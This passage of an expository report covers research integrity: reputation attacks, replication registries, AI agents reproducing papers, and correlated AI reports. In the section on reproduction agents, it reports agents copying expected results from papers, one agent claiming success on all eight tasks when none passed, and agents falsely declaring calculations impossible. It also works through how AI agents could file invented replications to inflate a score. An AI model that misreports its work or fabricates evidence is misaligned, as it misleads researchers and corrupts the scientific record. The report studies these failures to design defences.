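Prost simulated three attacks on populations of 3,000 invented researchers. In the first, fake accounts with little trust cite the attacker. In the second, the attacker joins a ring of ordinary members who cite one another. In the third, the attacker publishes many generated papers, which average 0.1 citations each. The table shows the change in the attacker's rank, in percentile points, before subtracting the cost of the attack. The newcomer has one strong paper.

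| Attack | Established author, lowest signal | Established author, average | Newcomer, lowest signal | Newcomer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 citations from fake accounts | −49.6 | +0.5 | −60.0 | +14.6 |
| 400 citations from fake accounts | −58.5 | +15.8 | −61.8 | +42.0 |
| 20 citations from a ring | −17.5 | −10.8 | −48.3 | −15.3 |
| 400 citations from a ring | −58.5 | −11.6 | −61.8 | −10.7 |
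| 5 generated papers | +0.8 | −6.0 | +3.1 | −10.4 |
| 50 generated papers | −52.6 | −14.1 | −61.4 | −2.3 |

Ranking by the lowest signal heavily penalizes all the larger attacks. A small flood of papers still benefits the attacker slightly, because the screen has to allow for the few uncited papers that honest authors also publish.

If twenty citations from fake accounts can take 50 points from an established author, a rival could also attack an honest author by directing fake citations at them. The simulations do not test this attack. MagMell would send the victim's account to a human examiner, who could lift the penalty, but the attacker could repeat the attack on many people at little expense.

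A screen that flags the most unusual 2 per cent of accounts cannot catch a ring that makes up 5 per cent of them. In a second simulation, members of such a ring ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. Prost then added a fixed limit, which authors cross if they return more than half of the citations they receive, and the ring's members fell to 27 points below the honest authors. An honest author with five citations would cross that limit by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

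### The price for honest authors

The ranking is also less accurate for honest accounts. Prost measured the correlation between each method's ranking of these accounts and their true quality, which is known because the accounts are simulated. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Normal conditions | When citations say little about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest signal | 0.51 | 0.31 |
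| Recognition alone | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary average | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together and takes a root, may be a better compromise. It ranked honest authors more accurately than the lowest signal did, and every attack in the test still lowered the attacker's rank. But a large gain on one signal can offset a loss on another. The newcomer's penalty for fake citations shrank from 26 points to 16 as the number of fakes grew from 20 to 400. Prost accepts that the results do not show which method is better. A planned simulation with attackers who learn from experience has not yet been run.

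About 7 per cent of honest accounts lose rank because of a screen, typically by 37 points, and about 5 per cent of honest accounts lose enough to go to a human examiner. Among honest researchers with an unusual habit, such as reading fast or working in bursts, 9.5 per cent go to an examiner, compared with 3.5 per cent of other honest researchers.

Newcomers depend heavily on having their work seen. In the simulation, when readers spent a tenth of their reading on the least-read papers, the chance that an average newcomer's paper got at least five reads within eight weeks rose from 5 per cent to 51 per cent. Under this rule, excellent newcomers reached the middle of the ranking in 10 weeks, and good newcomers in a poorly connected field reached it in 14. Newcomers with good but unorthodox ideas, which the community took a year to recognise, needed 72 weeks.

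A new account starts at about the 27th percentile, and 23 per cent of honest accounts would rank higher if they abandoned their existing account and opened a new one. Starting newcomers lower would reduce this incentive but would also disadvantage every honest newcomer. Prost leaves the problem to the vouching rules, which none of these simulations include.

### Why criticism is rarely settled

MagMell's members also stake reputation on their opinions of papers. Someone who stakes 10 points on a paper can gain or lose up to 3, depending on whether independent readers later cite it more or less than its authors' record predicted. Praising a paper that everyone already expects to do well therefore gains nothing. Informative opinions earn a small additional bonus. The loss for a mistaken criticism is 1.5 times as large, up to 4.5 points, to discourage attacks on rivals. The network can hold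 the stake for one to two years while citations accumulate.

In the simulation, this worked moderately well for praise. People who praised papers honestly earned 1.3 per cent of their stake on average, while those who praised papers at random lost 1.3 per cent. An earlier version that only counted later citations rewarded random praise, because any praise made a paper more visible and so increased its citations.

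It worked badly for criticism. A stake goes back unchanged if fewer than ten independent readers open the paper after the judgement, and 98 per cent of honest criticisms ended without a result for this reason. Criticised papers had an average of 1.4 independent readers, compared with 79 for praised papers. The main reason is that hardly anyone reads weak papers, even before they are criticised. When Prost removed the effect of criticism driving readers away, 97 per cent of criticisms still had no result.

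Making people read them helped only a little. When readers had to spend 15 per cent of their reading on criticised papers, 81 per cent of criticisms still went unsettled, and the match between honest authors' rank and quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73. (This simulation differs from the one behind the accuracy table, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

Stakes also affect who criticises. In a separate model where 20 per cent of judgements went unsettled, members who were indifferent to risk criticised 39 per cent of clearly overrated papers, while very cautious members criticised 15 per cent. A mistake does less harm to a senior researcher with a high reputation than to a junior one, who may also fear retaliation because MagMell cannot yet hide a critic's identity. Prost proposes capping the losses on two criticisms a year for members in the lower half of the reputation scale, but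 has not tested the cap.

Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that no reputation system in use both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for AI agents' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. For MagMell, Prost suggests settling criticisms with evidence that does not depend on a paper's popularity, such as the verdict of a randomly chosen panel or a report from someone who tried to replicate the result. Either would take far more work than a citation, and a replication report can be fake.

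## Replication registries

Replication reports like those Prost would use to settle criticisms are hard to find, because researchers publish them in many journals, on preprint servers and in the supplementary files of large projects. A replication registry is a public database that links published claims to later attempts to replicate or reproduce them. Retraction databases similarly list papers that journals have withdrawn.

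### What gets into a registry

The broadest registry of replications is probably FLoRA, the Library of Reproduction and Replication Attempts. A small team and more than two hundred volunteers build it at FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* reports that FLoRA held more than 4,400 original findings in September 2026. Earlier that year, it held about 2,100 pairs of original studies and attempts to repeat them.

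FLoRA accepts reports from any field of the sciences and humanities. According to FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, a replication qualifies only if it tests a central claim of a named earlier study and its authors say, before giving their results, that they are repeating that study. For reproductions, FLoRA records separately whether they obtained the original numbers and whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses.

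*Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, describes how FLoRA adds entries. Software searches two large indexes for titles and abstracts that mention replication. A language model then helps to identify the original study, the outcome and the sentence that reports it. Two people check each entry against the report, but they don't check whether the report is sound, and the label "successful", "failed" or "mixed" follows the replicators' own account. A paper mill that published an invented replication could therefore get it listed as a success. FLoRA limits the harm by listing each attempt separately, with its source, instead of combining attempts into a score.

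FORRT's older database, FReD, also holds statistical data on each replication, so it grows more slowly. *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* (Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo, 2026) reports that it held just over 1,000 replications in May.

The Institute for Replication organises its own checks. Its teams mostly reanalyse the original data of recent papers in economics and political science, and each team files a report in a standard format. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) summarises the first 110 papers.

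The Retraction Watch Database is much larger, with over 68,000 retractions in late November 2026, according to Retraction Watch. Crossref, a DOI agency for scholarly publishers, acquired the database in 2023 and made it free. Retraction Watch staff gather retractions from publishers' websites and other sources, check each one by hand and update the list every working day. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page says that coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts more than 130,000 retracted or withdrawn publications since 2000. Its count draws on a wider range of sources, so a paper missing from one list may be on the other.

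### From a paper to its entry

A person can search FLoRA by DOI, title or author. A program normally starts from the DOI. FORRT's *Has anything in your library been replicated?* describes a plugin for Zotero, a program that stores researchers' references, and uses a famous 2010 paper on "power posing" as its example:

1. The plugin computes a hash of the paper's DOI and sends only the first three characters, 494, to FLoRA's server.
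2. The server returns every record whose DOI has a hash starting with 494.
3. The plugin picks out the matching record on the user's own computer.

There are 16³ = 4,096 possible codes, and each stands for a very large number of DOIs, so the code does not reveal to the server which paper the user looked up. In October 2026 the power-posing record listed three replications, of which one had mixed results and two failed.

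A program can query Crossref for retractions. The "update-to" field in a retraction notice's record gives the DOI of the retracted paper and shows whether the publisher or Retraction Watch reported the retraction. Crossref notes that the same retraction can appear more than once. A program that has only the paper's DOI can download the full Retraction Watch file and search for the DOI in the column for original papers. It also has to check the type of each notice, because the file includes reinstatements.

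A DOI identifies a whole paper, but a replication may test only one of the paper's experiments. A reader who relies on a particular experiment therefore has to open the replication report to see whether it covers that experiment.

### One replication, five verdicts

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report one of the largest replication projects so far. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked each plan in advance, and the samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting the original effect if it was real and as big as reported.

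About half of the papers (49.3 per cent) replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Counting each claim separately gives 55.1 per cent. The effects were also much weaker, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some decline was to be expected, because the project chose only positive results, and a few of those were presumably positive by luck.

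Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other measures of success, and the rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. An invented study with roughly the project's median figures shows why they differ so much. The original team tested 206 people and found a correlation of 0.25. The replication team tested 545 and found 0.10. Simple versions of five of the measures give these verdicts:

| Measure of success | Result | Verdict |
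|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | p ≈ 0.02 | Success |
| Both studies pooled give a significant effect | Correlation of 0.14, p ≈ 0.0001 | Success |
| The new effect is in the range to expect, given chance variation in both studies | 0.10 is just inside 0.09 to 0.39 | Success |
| The new effect is in the original's 95% confidence interval | 0.10 is outside 0.12 to 0.37 | Failure |
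| The original effect is in the replication's 95% confidence interval | 0.25 is outside 0.02 to 0.18 | Failure |

Pooling gave the project's highest rate. It is lenient because the original result, which was positive by design, counts as part of the evidence. The last measure in the table gave the lowest rate. Under this measure, a replication that finds a real but smaller effect counts as a failure. The measure also becomes stricter with larger replication samples, because they narrow the interval.

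The right measure depends on what the reader needs to know. Somebody who wants to know whether an effect exists can use the first, but a doctor choosing a dose needs the size of the effect, which a registry entry omits if it gives only "successful".

The Institute for Replication's results also depend on how replication is defined. Brodeur and colleagues could reproduce the published results in 85 per cent of cases with the original data and code. When teams made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72 per cent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. For reanalyses that changed the outcome measure, the share was 45 per cent. More experienced teams found fewer results to be robust, so a judgement of robustness may be less reliable when it comes from a less experienced team.

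The 85 per cent figure comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023 in journals that require authors to share data, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a possible upper bound. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 600 older papers from 62 journals. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, gives the equivalent rate for that sample as 53.6 per cent and points out that many journals tightened their data rules only after those papers had appeared.

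### AI agents that reproduce papers

AI agents could fill the registries much faster than volunteers, at least with reproductions. The quality of their work depends mostly on the materials available to them.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code of 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4 per cent of the results right and Codex 62.1 per cent. Claude Code got every result right in 78 per cent of the papers, and Codex in 36 per cent. The conditions were favourable because, apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the benchmark included only results that people had already reproduced three times.

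The agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) did not have the original code, so they had to write their own from the original paper's description. The strongest models matched a little over 40 per cent of the coefficients exactly. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent redid calculations from 111 computational physics papers and came within 5 per cent of the published value for 76 per cent of 571 claims.

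Agents succeed less often when they have to reproduce everything. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best of ten agents completed only 13 in full, although it earned 59 per cent of the available marks. The agents often built plausible models and ran them, but were weakest at validating the results. Open-weight models did little better on the machine learning papers in *RECLAIM* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 out of 100, and its success rate fell from 41 per cent on the easiest tier of tasks to 12 per cent on tasks where it had to reimplement the method.

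An agent's verdict can be wrong in either direction. Alizadeh and colleagues' ten impossible tasks lacked the necessary data or code, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks dropped to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. In a registry, each wrong answer would have been a false confirmation. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

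Agents also report false failures. In early runs, the physics agent often declared a calculation impossible when the software could do it. The problem disappeared once the researchers gave the agent two short reference files and told it to consult them before giving up. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that an agent reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims from 20 papers and failed on 420. It attributes 251 of the failures to problems with the data and 48 to the agent's own errors. A registry that recorded all 420 simply as "failed" would be unfair to many authors.

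Using an AI agent to assess a paper's reproducibility can be very cheap. *PaperRepro* (2026) lists three earlier agents that cost between $1.20 and $2.03 per paper. They rated the reproducibility of 112 papers on a four-point scale and were right about 11 to 21 per cent of them, whereas random guessing would have been right about 25 per cent of the time. Machine learning papers can cost far more to assess, and *RECLAIM* allowed up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 for a single paper.

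It is probably safest for a registry to hide the published results until the agent has committed to its own, and to store the agent's code and output with the verdict so that a person can check a surprising failure without starting again.

### The PROOF Ladder

The astronomer Barnes proposes the PROOF Ladder in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (November 2026). It is a scale for how well researchers have controlled and documented an analysis that AI agents wrote. Each level includes the ones below it.

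| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Code and data under version control, with tests covering nearly all the code |
| 2. Published | Public data and a full statement of how the authors used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions and hashes that let others recreate the results, ideally byte for byte |
| 4. Traceable | The history of every file back to the raw data, with all AI prompts and a log of human changes |
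| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis written with at least one different AI agent, giving results close enough to the first |
| 6. Attested | Public, verifiable statements by independent researchers that they also regenerated the results, using several agents |

Regeneration is more demanding than reproduction. The researcher uses the published paper as a plan and builds a new analysis with another agent, rather than rerunning the old code. The numbers will rarely match exactly, so the authors must publish in advance the range they would accept for each one. Regeneration should expose coding errors by the first agent that another agent would be unlikely to repeat.

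Some errors would survive even at the top level. Suppose that a fault in a telescope's detector makes a star seem to dim every ten days, and astronomers conclude that a planet is passing in front of it. Three independent researchers regenerate the analysis from the same raw observations, find the same dimming and sign statements to that effect. Their statements are true even though there is no planet. Only new observations, preferably with a different telescope, would reveal the mistake.

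Errors can come from the method as well as the data. If the paper recommends an unsuitable statistical test, everyone who follows the paper may apply it. Agents from different companies may also have learned the same faulty formula from the same public code. Barnes acknowledges that corrupt observations, misunderstandings and identical bugs can go undetected, and does not present Level 6 as proof that a result is correct. Researchers also choose the acceptable ranges for their own papers, and a wide enough range will accept almost any result.

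Barnes expects Level 6 to be reserved at first for spectacular claims, such as the discovery of life on another planet. The software that accompanies the proposal can confirm a project only up to Level 3.

### How to fake a replication score

The temptation to sign a false statement grows if a program turns the statements into a score. Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, proposes a publishing system for AI agents in which every paper has such a score:

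replication score = Σ *w*ᵢ*o*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *o* is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failed one, and the weight *w* is higher the more closely the replication followed the original method. A paper that nobody has tried to replicate gets 0.5.

Suppose that three honest teams try to replicate a paper and all fail. With equal weights, the score is 0 / 3 = 0. The author then has AI agents file 27 invented successes, and the score becomes 27 / 30 = 0.9. In general:

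invented successes needed = honest failures × target / (1 − target)

Unequal weights could make the attack easier. Someone who invents a replication can claim to have followed the original method exactly and so earn a weight of 1. If the honest teams had changed some details and received weights of 0.5 each, 14 invented replications would be enough to pass 0.9. A paper that nobody has tested is even easier to attack, because a single invented success raises it from 0.5 to 1. A rival could also use one invented failure to lower it to 0.

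The replication score makes up 35 per cent of a paper's overall rating. In Dogah's worked example, an untested paper has a rating of 0.74. Three honestly reported failures would lower it to 0.57, and the 27 invented replications would then raise it to 0.88. People who had staked reputation on the paper would also earn a bonus once the replication score passed a threshold. They would lose their stake only if the paper was retracted, however many replications failed.

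Traxia has some defences. Each replication is itself a Traxia paper, which AI reviewers and then a human must accept, and each agent must be linked to a researcher's ORCID iD. But Dogah concedes that a capable agent could fabricate a convincing account of its reasoning. To stop people from inflating their citation counts, Traxia gives citations from agents under the author's own iD a tenth of the normal weight, but Dogah does not extend this discount to replications. With the discount, the 27 invented replications would count as 2.7 and the score would be 2.7 / 5.7, or 0.47. Traxia is still partly a prototype and has not yet had a full security analysis.

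The registry could also require a signed record of each run, like those K-Veritas makes. The attacker would then have to run something 27 times, but at the $2 estimated earlier for a fake run, that would cost only $54, which is little protection. The records would be more useful for showing what each entry tested, since an entry that used the original data file is a reproduction and should not count as a replication. For a survey or a laboratory experiment, a run record covers only the analysis.

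Requiring known, independent replicators makes a bigger difference:

| What the registry counts | Successes | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 27 | 3 | 0.90 |
| One entry per person, when one person runs all 27 agents | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| One entry per person, when the attacker borrows four more names | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Only people with no ties to the authors, when the registry finds all five ties | 0 | 3 | 0 |

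Borrowed names are the weak point of a replication registry, as they are of any defence against Sybil attacks. A registry can easily check for past co-authorship or a shared employer, but not for a payment. In a small field, a strict rule against such ties might also exclude nearly everyone competent to do the replication. A registry can reduce the reward for cheating by showing each entry, with names and dates, instead of a score. A reader who sees three failures from established laboratories followed by 27 successes in one week will probably distrust the successes.

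### Which studies get replicated

Röseler and colleagues say that it is unknown whether the findings would replicate for more than 95 per cent of psychological research, and psychology has had more replication projects than most fields. OpenAlex indexes over 200 million scholarly works, according to Dogah. FLoRA's 4,400 findings amount to about one for every 45,000 of them, though many of those works contain nothing to replicate. A search will therefore find no entry for most papers, and a missing entry is not evidence for or against a paper.

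The findings that have entries are not typical. Researchers tend to replicate findings that are famous, or cheap and quick to repeat. Tyner and colleagues selected papers at random but could run replications only where they found a willing team with the right skills and equipment. Psychology made up 24 per cent of the papers selected but 35 per cent of those whose replications were completed. The Institute for Replication's sample leans towards studies with public data.

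Selective publication adds another bias. Weinerova and colleagues describe doctoral students who fail to replicate a result, suspect that they made a mistake and never publish. Some kinds of reproduction have the bias built in, because checkers typically issue a certificate only when the numbers match. FORRT therefore warns against using FLoRA's totals to estimate how much of science replicates.

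### Disputes over failed replications

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often reply, sometimes correctly, that the replication did not test their claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. A replication can also fail by chance or because the new team made a mistake. A successful replication is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies may use the same faulty questionnaire.

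FORRT treats its outcome labels as a starting point and advises readers to compare all the replications of a finding. A registry could also record the original authors' reply beside the result, and ask them and the replicators to agree on the method and the measure of success before anyone collects data.

So far, replications seem to have little effect on what researchers cite. FORRT finds no apparent association between a replication's outcome and later citations of the original study, and original studies keep gaining citations even after a failed replication. This comparison is only descriptive, because researchers do not choose studies to replicate at random.

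### Who pays

Public money and unpaid work support most of this. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the programme behind Tyner and colleagues' project, and a UK Research and Innovation grant funds much of FLoRA's current development. The Institute for Replication holds one-day "replication games", at which small teams start work on a paper from a shortlist. Teams took 13 working days on average to finish, so the first 110 papers took roughly 1,400 team-days, nearly all spent reanalysing existing data.

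Grants end, but a registry needs upkeep for as long as people consult it. PsychFileDrawer, an earlier site for psychology replications, is now available only through the Internet Archive. Copies at several libraries would protect existing entries, but somebody would still have to add new ones and correct mistakes.

AI agents will probably make reproductions cheap enough for a journal to run one on every paper that comes with data and code. Replications that need patients, animals or telescope time will stay expensive. Funders that want these replications have to pay for them directly, because researchers gain more from a new finding than from checking someone else's.

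## An experiment on many AI reports drawn from one source

A registry can check that ten reports come from ten unconnected people, but all ten may have analysed the same dataset. If the data are wrong, the reports will probably all be wrong, even if everyone reported honestly. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds nothing to what the reader already has. The name refers to the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Epistemic Sybils make one piece of evidence look like many, and they can arise by accident, as when an AI system gives one paper to ten agents and collects ten summaries.

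### When a new report adds nothing

Bara defines an epistemic Sybil with one equation:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

- Θ (theta) is whatever the reader wants to know, such as whether a treatment works.
- R is the set of reports the reader already has.
- Z is the new report.
- I(Θ; Z | R) is the amount of information that Z gives about Θ to somebody who already knows R.

If the amount is zero, the reader should be exactly as confident after reading Z as before. For example, if a reader has the full report of a drug trial and then finds a news story that only summarises it, the story is an epistemic Sybil, even though it has a different author and different wording. If the full report left out side effects, a later paper on side effects in the same trial would not be an epistemic Sybil for a reader who wants to know whether the drug is safe.

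The trial's data are the evidence root, the original observations from which the reports derive. Reports made only from one root cannot together contain more information about Θ than the root does. A second report can still add information that the first one left out.

### Identical reports, different histories

Suppose two reports say that a treatment works. Such reports are right 70 per cent of the time, and the reader began with even odds that the treatment works.

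| How the second report came about | Chance that the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Its author copied the first report | 0.70 |
| Its author ran a separate trial | 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845 |

Two reports can be word-for-word the same whether they are copies from one source or come from separate trials. A method that uses only the reports must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Its best answer is the midpoint, about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in either case. Bara proves that this holds even if the method is given the reports' accuracy. The gap is much wider with ten reports, because ten copies still give 0.70 while ten separate trials give more than 0.999.

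Similar wording can still suggest copying, but to be certain, a reader needs to know where the reports came from.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model in Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies and estimated each company's total. A memo might list revenue of 200 for one division, 60 per cent as much for a second, and 20 per cent growth from 150 for a third. The total is then 200 + 120 + 180 = 500.

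The model's answer can differ from the company's true revenue because the memo is slightly off, by an amount that Bara drew at random, and because the model sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong. The companies were invented, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

For each company, Bara combined the model's answers into one estimate with a 95 per cent interval, a range that should contain the true revenue about 95 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it. The simplest method treats the answers as independent, so the interval gets narrower with every answer. The table shows this method's coverage across 300 companies.

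| Reports per company | Memos (evidence roots) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.940 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.263 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.927 |

With 32 reports on one memo, the method was wrong about three times in four, although its stated success rate was 95 per cent. When each of 16 reports had its own memo, the method was right almost as often as it should be (last row), which shows that the number of reports was not itself the problem.

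Bara also tried a method that took into account which reports shared a memo. Its coverage for reports on one memo was much better, between 0.850 and 0.940, but still too low. The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo, whereas the method assumed it would make new ones that averaged out. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated a correlation of 0.719 between the model's errors on the same memo, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Allowing for this correlation raised the coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953.

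Bara decided to test that last correction only after seeing the simpler one fall short, so its result deserves a little less weight than the others. The experiment shows clearly how overconfidence arises, but it used only one small model and one kind of memo, and the size of the effect could be very different for scientific papers.

### The discount for dependent reports

A simple formula estimates how many independent reports a group of related ones is worth:

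effective number = *m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

Here *m* is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ is 0, the reports are independent and all of them count. If ρ is 1, they count as one. For 32 reports with a correlation of 0.7:

32 / [1 + 0.7 × 31] = 32 / 22.7 ≈ 1.4

| Correlation ρ | 2 reports | 8 reports | 32 reports | Unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
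| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last column is 1/ρ, the upper limit however many reports there are. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many reports. At ρ = 0.1, the hundredth report adds almost nothing.

The ρ in the formula covers every error the reports share, so it differs from the experiment's 0.719, which covers only the model's own mistakes. The memo's error alone gives a ρ of about 0.33, at which 32 reports would count as 2.8 independent reports. Adding the model's repeated mistakes raises ρ to about 0.81, and the 32 reports then count as only 1.2.

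Statisticians have long used this formula in survey sampling. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposed it for combining a language model's readings of related sources, but only as a rule of thumb. Bara shows that it is exact if:

- each report gives a number whose errors follow a normal distribution;
- all the reports are equally accurate;
- every pair of reports has the same correlation, and somebody knows what it is.

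Published papers rarely meet these conditions. For yes-or-no reports, the formula gives dependent reports too much weight. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, whereas the formula gives 1.88. This error is small compared with that of counting all three as independent. Estimating ρ is usually the harder problem, because nobody has measured it for most groups of papers.

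The formula also assumes that the root contains some real evidence. If ten papers analyse an invented trial, the discount might reduce them to the equivalent of 1.4 papers, when they should count as zero.

### Removing similar texts

Many systems try to avoid double counting by grouping reports with similar wording and counting each group once. Bara tested this approach with four reports on each of 200 fictional companies. The four reports came from either one memo or four different memos, and their explanations were worded either alike or differently. To vary the wording without affecting the estimates, Bara replaced the model's explanations with standard texts.

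Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which could easily be chance, whereas a perfect method would have found three more groups. The grouping depended on the wording and hardly at all on the source. Making the method stricter or more lenient did not help. At every setting, it either merged at least 84.6 per cent of the pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6 per cent of the pairs from the same memo.

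Bara designed the test to make wording misleading, so it does not show how often such methods fail in practice. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports a more realistic test using 200 news articles. A standard text-matching program linked 92 per cent of the copies to their originals when the articles were lightly edited, as newspapers edit agency stories, but none when language models rewrote them.

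Comparing the names, dates and figures in two articles worked better. It detected 91 per cent of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. But when journalists had written separate articles from the same source, it linked only 11 of 63 pairs, because the journalists had added their own details. Scientists who analyse the same dataset also add a lot of their own material, so their papers would probably be just as hard to link.

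### Whether language models notice

Metales and colleagues also asked language models to judge false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 per cent of the claims when given one report, and 90 per cent when given the same text from three outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose less, from 64 to 76 per cent. When a note said that all three reports reprinted one story, Gemini stopped accepting false claims, but it stopped accepting true ones too. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against the claim, when it should have counted the three reports as one.

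A model can identify two papers as coming from the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report from STRIVE, a trial of a migraine drug. The model correctly identified which of two further papers came from an independent trial all ten times it was asked. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked a later analysis of STRIVE as independent corroboration all five times. It made the same mistake with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In two further cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none. The other models' results were mixed.

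When Shao and colleagues told models which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated, the strongest models weighted the reports accurately. Where three agreeing reports were equivalent to 1.702 independent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, weighted them at 2.640. Telling the two strongest models to count each source only once made their answers worse when the reports had independent errors, because the models then ignored useful evidence.

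Using models from different companies removes only some of the dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. The discount formula counts these three as about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the same formula and found that nine AI judges counted as 2.18 independent judges. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

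### Many papers on one dataset

If a health survey recruited unusually fit volunteers, every paper that uses its data can inherit the bias. Ten such papers are reanalyses of the same data and do not count as ten replications. Paper mills make the problem worse by producing formulaic papers from public datasets, and honest AI agents could also make it worse.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI agents nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, with one question per dataset. About two-thirds of the runs passed an AI audit of their methods, and even these often reached opposite conclusions. Agents told to look hard for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible.

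The discount formula would not correct for authors who publish only the analyses that agree, because it covers only the reports a reader can see. Publishing every analysis would be more useful, since readers could see how much the answer depends on the authors' choices.

Reviews that cite other reviews can make a weak original source even harder to notice. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that says a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204 and calls the date "widely documented across multiple sources". All the sources trace back to one anonymous forum post, whose author admitted to guessing. A reader who checks only the latest scientific review can make the same mistake.

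### One ivermectin trial in several meta-analyses

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt reported that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, had cut deaths by more than 90 per cent. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes how the trial entered a prominent review by Kory and colleagues, along with many others. The trial supplied the review's largest group of hospital patients and affected all its meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies.

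*Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Cruciani and colleagues, also included the Egyptian trial. Among 304 severely ill patients, they found a death rate 17 percentage points lower with ivermectin. Without the trial, the difference was 14 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The preprint server Research Square had withdrawn the trial report on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. Cruciani and colleagues submitted their paper that August and, according to their later *Correction*, did not know about the withdrawal.

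Anyone who treated the two reviews as separate confirmations counted the same Egyptian patients twice. Kory and colleagues later reported that leaving out the trial hardly changed their results, but they had also added data from three other studies without saying so.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials and found that 312 had been included in meta-analyses, each in about 13 on average. When they removed the retracted trials and recalculated, the effect changed direction in 8.4 per cent of the meta-analyses and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0 per cent. Most conclusions held, usually because other trials supported them. Results were more likely to change when a meta-analysis included few studies. Earlier studies disagree about how much removing retracted papers matters.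 *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing them made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it altered more than half.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 per cent of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

### What signed lineage adds

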